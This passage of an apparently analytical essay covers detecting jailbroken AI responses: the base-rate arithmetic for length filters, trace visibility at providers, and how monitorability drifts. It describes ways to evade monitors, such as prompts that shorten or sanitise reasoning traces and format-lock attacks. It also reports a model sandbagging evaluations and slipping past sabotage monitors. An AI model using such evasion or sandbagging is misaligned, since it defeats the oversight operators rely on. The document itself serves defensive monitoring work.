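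The closest equivalent would be to compare responses that complied with one another. A curve that is high from the start would mean that the model was ready to comply without reasoning, while one that rises late would suggest that it reasoned its way into compliance, as Mao and colleagues describe. A developer could use this to choose between training the model to recognise more jailbreak prompts and training it to stop overriding its own objections.

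For detection, the compliance rate at the latest available cut would be more useful than the area, because it estimates what the model would do if it answered now. Measuring it requires several extra responses at each cut and a judge to label them, whereas maths answers can be checked automatically. Once the trace is complete, it is simpler to judge the actual response.

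## Using these signals on live traffic

Most of the studies above used test sets in which compliance and refusal were both common. On a live service, jailbreaks are rare and most users ask for nothing harmful. Even if a detector keeps the recall and false-positive rate it had in testing, almost all of its alerts can therefore be false.

### The arithmetic of rare jailbreaks

Suppose that 1 response in every 100 is a compliant answer to a jailbreak prompt, and that an operator flags every response of at least 661 tokens. Failure-First proposes this threshold in *VerbosityGuard*, where the filter had a recall of 0.629 and a false-positive rate of 0.373. Of 100,000 responses, 1,000 are compliant jailbreaks and the filter flags 629 of them. It also flags 0.373 × 99,000 = 36,927 of the others, so

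precision = 629 / (629 + 36,927) = 1.7%

On live traffic, only about one alarm in 60 is correct. In the project's own data, 59% of alarms were correct, because 46% of the responses there were compliant.

For any detector, the effect of an alarm depends on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × recall / false-positive rate

An alarm here multiplies the odds that a response is a compliant jailbreak by 1.69, which raises the probability from 1% to 1.7%. If only 1 response in 10,000 were a compliant jailbreak, about one alarm in 5,900 would be correct.

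Failure-First gives figures for three other thresholds. The last column applies them to traffic with one compliant jailbreak per 100 responses.

| Threshold, in tokens | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision on the test data | Precision at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 55% | 1.5% |
| 661 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 59% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 62% | 1.9% |
| 1,500 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 66% | 2.3% |

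Raising the threshold hardly helps. For half of the alarms to be correct, recall would have to be 99 times the false-positive rate. At a recall of 0.629, the filter would have to flag no more than 0.64% of the other responses. Failure-First notes that its figures do not apply to production traffic, where, by its estimate, more than 99% of requests are benign.

### Ordinary answers are long too

Even the 1.7% depends on the doubtful assumption that helpful answers to harmless requests exceed 661 tokens no more often than refusals do. Failure-First measured the false-positive rate on refusals, but most live responses are such answers.

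Responses to harmless requests probably exceed the length threshold more often than refusals do. If safety training has made refusals short, as Failure-First suggests, it would not have shortened an explanation of how to repot an orchid in the same way. The filter may therefore separate refusals from all other responses, which helps little when refusals are a small part of the traffic.

Suppose 100 responses contain one compliant jailbreak, two refusals and 97 ordinary answers. If 20% of the ordinary answers are longer than the threshold, precision is 3.0%, which is higher than the first estimate. If 60% are longer, precision is 1.1%. If 80% are longer, it is 0.8%, which is lower than the 1% the operator would get by checking responses at random.

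The realistic figure depends on the service. A shop's support assistant may give short answers, while a coding assistant writes long ones. An operator can estimate the filter's false-positive rate without labelling anything, because when jailbreaks are rare, that rate is almost the same as the share of all responses the filter flags.

### The claimed 63% saving

Failure-First recommends running the filter first and having a language-model classifier read only the responses it flags. It estimates that a service with a million responses a day would make about 370,000 classifier calls instead of a million, but would miss 37% of jailbreaks.

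The 63% is the share of refusals below the threshold. The filter would save 63% of calls only if all other traffic were as short as refusals. Even on the project's own test data, it would have flagged 49% of the responses and so saved 51% of the calls. If 60% of ordinary answers exceed the threshold, the saving on the hypothetical traffic above is about 40%.

A random sample of the same size saves as many classifier calls, so it is a fair baseline for the filter. With 60% of ordinary answers over the threshold, the filter sends 59.6% of all responses to the classifier and catches 62.9% of the compliant jailbreaks. A random 59.6% of responses would catch 59.6% of them, so filtering by token count adds only about three percentage points.

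The saving also looks small compared with the number of jailbreaks missed. At Failure-First's price of about $0.01 per classifier call, the filter would save $6,300 a day by the paper's own estimate. If 1% of responses are compliant jailbreaks, 3,710 of them a day would skip the classifier, so the operator saves about $1.70 per missed jailbreak. That might be acceptable if the jailbreaks produce rude jokes, but it is hard to justify if they produce help with weapons.

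Attackers can lower the recall further with format-lock attacks that produce short compliant responses. These attacks succeeded 24% to 42% of the time on frontier models in Failure-First's experiments. On a service that streams its responses, the user has already received 660 tokens when the count reaches the threshold.

### What a defender can see in late 2026

A company that builds on a hosted model can always count response tokens, but it has limited access to the trace. The table draws on developer guides from OpenAI and Google and on Anthropic's *Thinking*.

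| Provider | Raw trace | Summary | Thinking-token count | Control over the amount of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | On request, for models that support it | Yes, in the usage data | Effort settings from "none" to "max", depending on the model |
| Anthropic | No | On request for newer models, by default for older ones | Yes, in the usage data | Effort settings; some models cannot turn thinking off |
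| Google | No | On request | Yes, in the usage data | Levels from "minimal" to "high", or a token budget on older models |

Summaries are a weak substitute for the trace, and Anthropic uses a different model to write them. Anthropic can also replace parts of the reasoning with an encrypted block for safety reasons, so a monitor may lose the most important parts of the text. Such a block might itself be a useful signal, but none of the detection studies described earlier tested it. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the response is not a reliable workaround, since several recent models may refuse.

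Outsiders can see more of the reasoning from open-weight models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, includes reasoning text in its responses by default when a model outputs it. A customer of such a service can run a text monitor on the actual trace.

Probes need access to a model's internal state, so only developers of closed models and people who host open-weight models, such as gpt-oss or Qwen3, can run them. A company that rents access to a closed model could run a probe on a second, open model that reads the same conversation, but that probe would be a content classifier because it couldn't read the internal state of the model that wrote the response.

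Tool use also complicates the count. An agent may think, call a tool, read the result and think again, so one reported total can cover several stretches of reasoning. The studies of trace length had one trace followed by one response, so their thresholds do not apply to these totals.

### Why the signals drift

A threshold can also fail even if the attacks stay the same. Suppose an operator sets an alarm at 1,000 thinking tokens while the model runs at medium effort, then switches to low effort to save money. The traces get shorter and the alarms stop, although the model may comply just as often. Switching models can also change the effort level unintentionally, because defaults differ between models.

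Users can shorten a model's reasoning trace through the prompt, and an attacker who suspects that a monitor checks trace length can do the same. When Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stated a token limit in the prompt for exam questions, Qwen3-14B's reasoning got shorter, though they caution that a shorter trace may mean only that the model stopped sooner. Google advises developers who want a longer response to limit thinking through instructions in the prompt.

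New models also write differently. Failure-First recommends response-length thresholds of about 400 tokens for Meta's Llama models, 800 for OpenAI's and 1,500 for Nvidia's, and notes that the signal's stability over time is unknown. Training on safe completions could weaken the signal, because a response that withholds the dangerous part but helps with the rest can be as long as a compliant one.

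Developers have a commercial reason to train for shorter traces, since thinking tokens take time and computation. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up by Luc Feron and a co-author, examines what else such training changes. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 maths problems, with eight attempts at each, and gave every attempt the reward

reward = accuracy × (1 − α · S(z)), where z = (length − mean) / standard deviation

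Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation come from the correct attempts at the same problem, S is a function that turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.4, a correct attempt of average length scores 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter scores 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer scores 0.71.

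Feron and his co-author tested whether training a model to write shorter traces makes it leave out what a monitor needs. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the model switched to the hinted answer, its trace used the hint as a reason more often after the length training than before, and the rate rose steadily as the traces got shorter. Shorter traces were already more faithful before the training, but in the version penalised most heavily for length, about 59% of the improvement remained after accounting for length.

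*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* had earlier found that length penalties reduce faithfulness. It searched traces for words such as "professor", so it also counted a trace as faithful if it mentioned the hint and then dismissed it. Feron and his co-author got similar results when they counted mentions, but faithfulness increased when they required the trace to rely on the hint. Training with a length penalty could therefore make a monitor that searches for keywords less accurate while helping one that follows the argument.

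None of this tests jailbreak compliance directly, and results from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on maths may not apply to a large commercial one. A more relevant side result is that, on tasks involving fraud and deception, the trained model gave more curt refusals and fewer soft, nuanced ones, while overall refusal rates changed little. Shorter refusals would be easier to tell from long compliant answers, but compliant answers might shrink too, because the penalty covered the answer as well as the trace. In either case, the old threshold would need to be reset.

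OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives more reason for concern about short traces. It found that monitors do better when models think for longer, and that monitors which see only a model's actions and final outputs do far worse than those which read the trace. This does not contradict the hint experiment, because a model that thinks briefly on one occasion differs from a model trained to be brief. But an operator who lowers the effort setting may get less effective monitoring as well as lower quality.

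If an automated grader reads the trace during training and penalises suspicious statements, the model can learn to omit them without changing its behaviour. Hiding the trace from the grader removes that pressure, but a model rewarded for innocent-looking responses might still learn to write innocent-looking traces.

### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, is the clearest report of decline in a deployed model. Astra controls what it writes in its trace better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

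Shorter outputs probably don't fully explain Astra's lower monitorability. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". If output length were the only cause, comparing outputs of equal length should mostly remove the gap.

OpenAI cautions that the evidence for the finding comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol on OpenAI's other evaluations. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

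In jailbreak compliance, unlike sabotage, the user has asked for the harmful content, so the model has no obvious reason to hide its plan. But OpenAI expects evasion to be possible when a task needs little reasoning, and many harmful requests need little. A user could also tell the model in the jailbreak prompt to keep its trace free of anything suspicious, and a model with better control over its trace would probably do this more successfully. The harmful content would still have to appear in the response, where a classifier can check for it.

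OpenAI also reports that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol. This makes detection harder, because a filter's precision falls as compliant jailbreaks become rarer. If they went from 1 in 100 responses to 1 in 200, the precision of the same length filter would drop from 1.7% to 0.8%.

### Layers, and what would justify each one

OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring on all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, and says this takes significant computation. Operators with smaller budgets have a reason to screen traffic first with a signal that takes little compute, and to run a more compute-intensive classifier only on what that signal flags.

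The table compares this design with simpler ones for a million responses, of which 10,000 are compliant jailbreaks, 20,000 are refusals and 970,000 are ordinary answers. In this example, the classifier catches 90% of the compliant jailbreaks it reads and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. These rates are invented and assumed to be the same for long and short responses.

| Design | Classifier calls | Jailbreaks caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
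|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reads everything | 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| Length filter first, 37.3% of ordinary answers over the threshold | 375,560 | 5,661 | 3,693 | 61% |
| Length filter first, 60% of ordinary answers over the threshold | 595,750 | 5,661 | 5,895 | 49% |
| Random sample first | 595,750 | 5,362 | 5,898 | 48% |

Nearly all of the precision comes from the classifier. The length filter mainly determines how much the classifier processes, and any jailbreaks the filter misses never reach the classifier. *VerbosityGuard* proposes adding a keyword rule between the two, which would miss more jailbreaks. If the rule kept 80% of the jailbreaks it received, at most half of all jailbreaks would reach the classifier (0.629 × 0.80 = 0.50).

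A good first layer would flag few ordinary answers and almost all compliant jailbreaks. If it flagged 10% of ordinary answers and 95% of compliant jailbreaks, for example, the classifier would run on about 108,500 responses and catch 8,550 jailbreaks, nearly as many as if it ran on every response. A probe is the most plausible candidate for operators with access to activations, since it adds very little computation. But it would have to reach such rates on the operator's own traffic, and probes can lose much of their accuracy on new data.

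The first layer is worth using only if its recall on compliant jailbreaks is clearly higher than the share of live traffic it flags, so an operator needs to know both figures. The operator also needs to test the classifier on the responses that the first layer passes to it, because its error rates on those responses may differ from its published ones. For example, a classifier that reads only the opening of a response would do badly behind a filter that selects long responses.

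Recall is much harder to measure than the flagged share. Estimating a recall of about 63% to within five percentage points requires about 360 known compliant jailbreaks. If 1 in 100 responses is a compliant jailbreak, an operator would have to label about 36,000 random responses to find that many. At 1 in 10,000, the operator would have to label about 3.6 million. Most operators will therefore have to use jailbreaks written by their own testers, which may be longer, cruder or more polished than those real attackers use.

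Auditing a small random sample of unflagged responses gives a partial check on missed jailbreaks. In the second design in the table, about 6 in every 1,000 unflagged responses are compliant jailbreaks, so labelling a few thousand a week would show whether misses were increasing. The operator can also track the share of responses flagged each day, which requires no labelling. If that share jumps on the day of a model update or a change in the effort setting, the threshold probably needs resetting.
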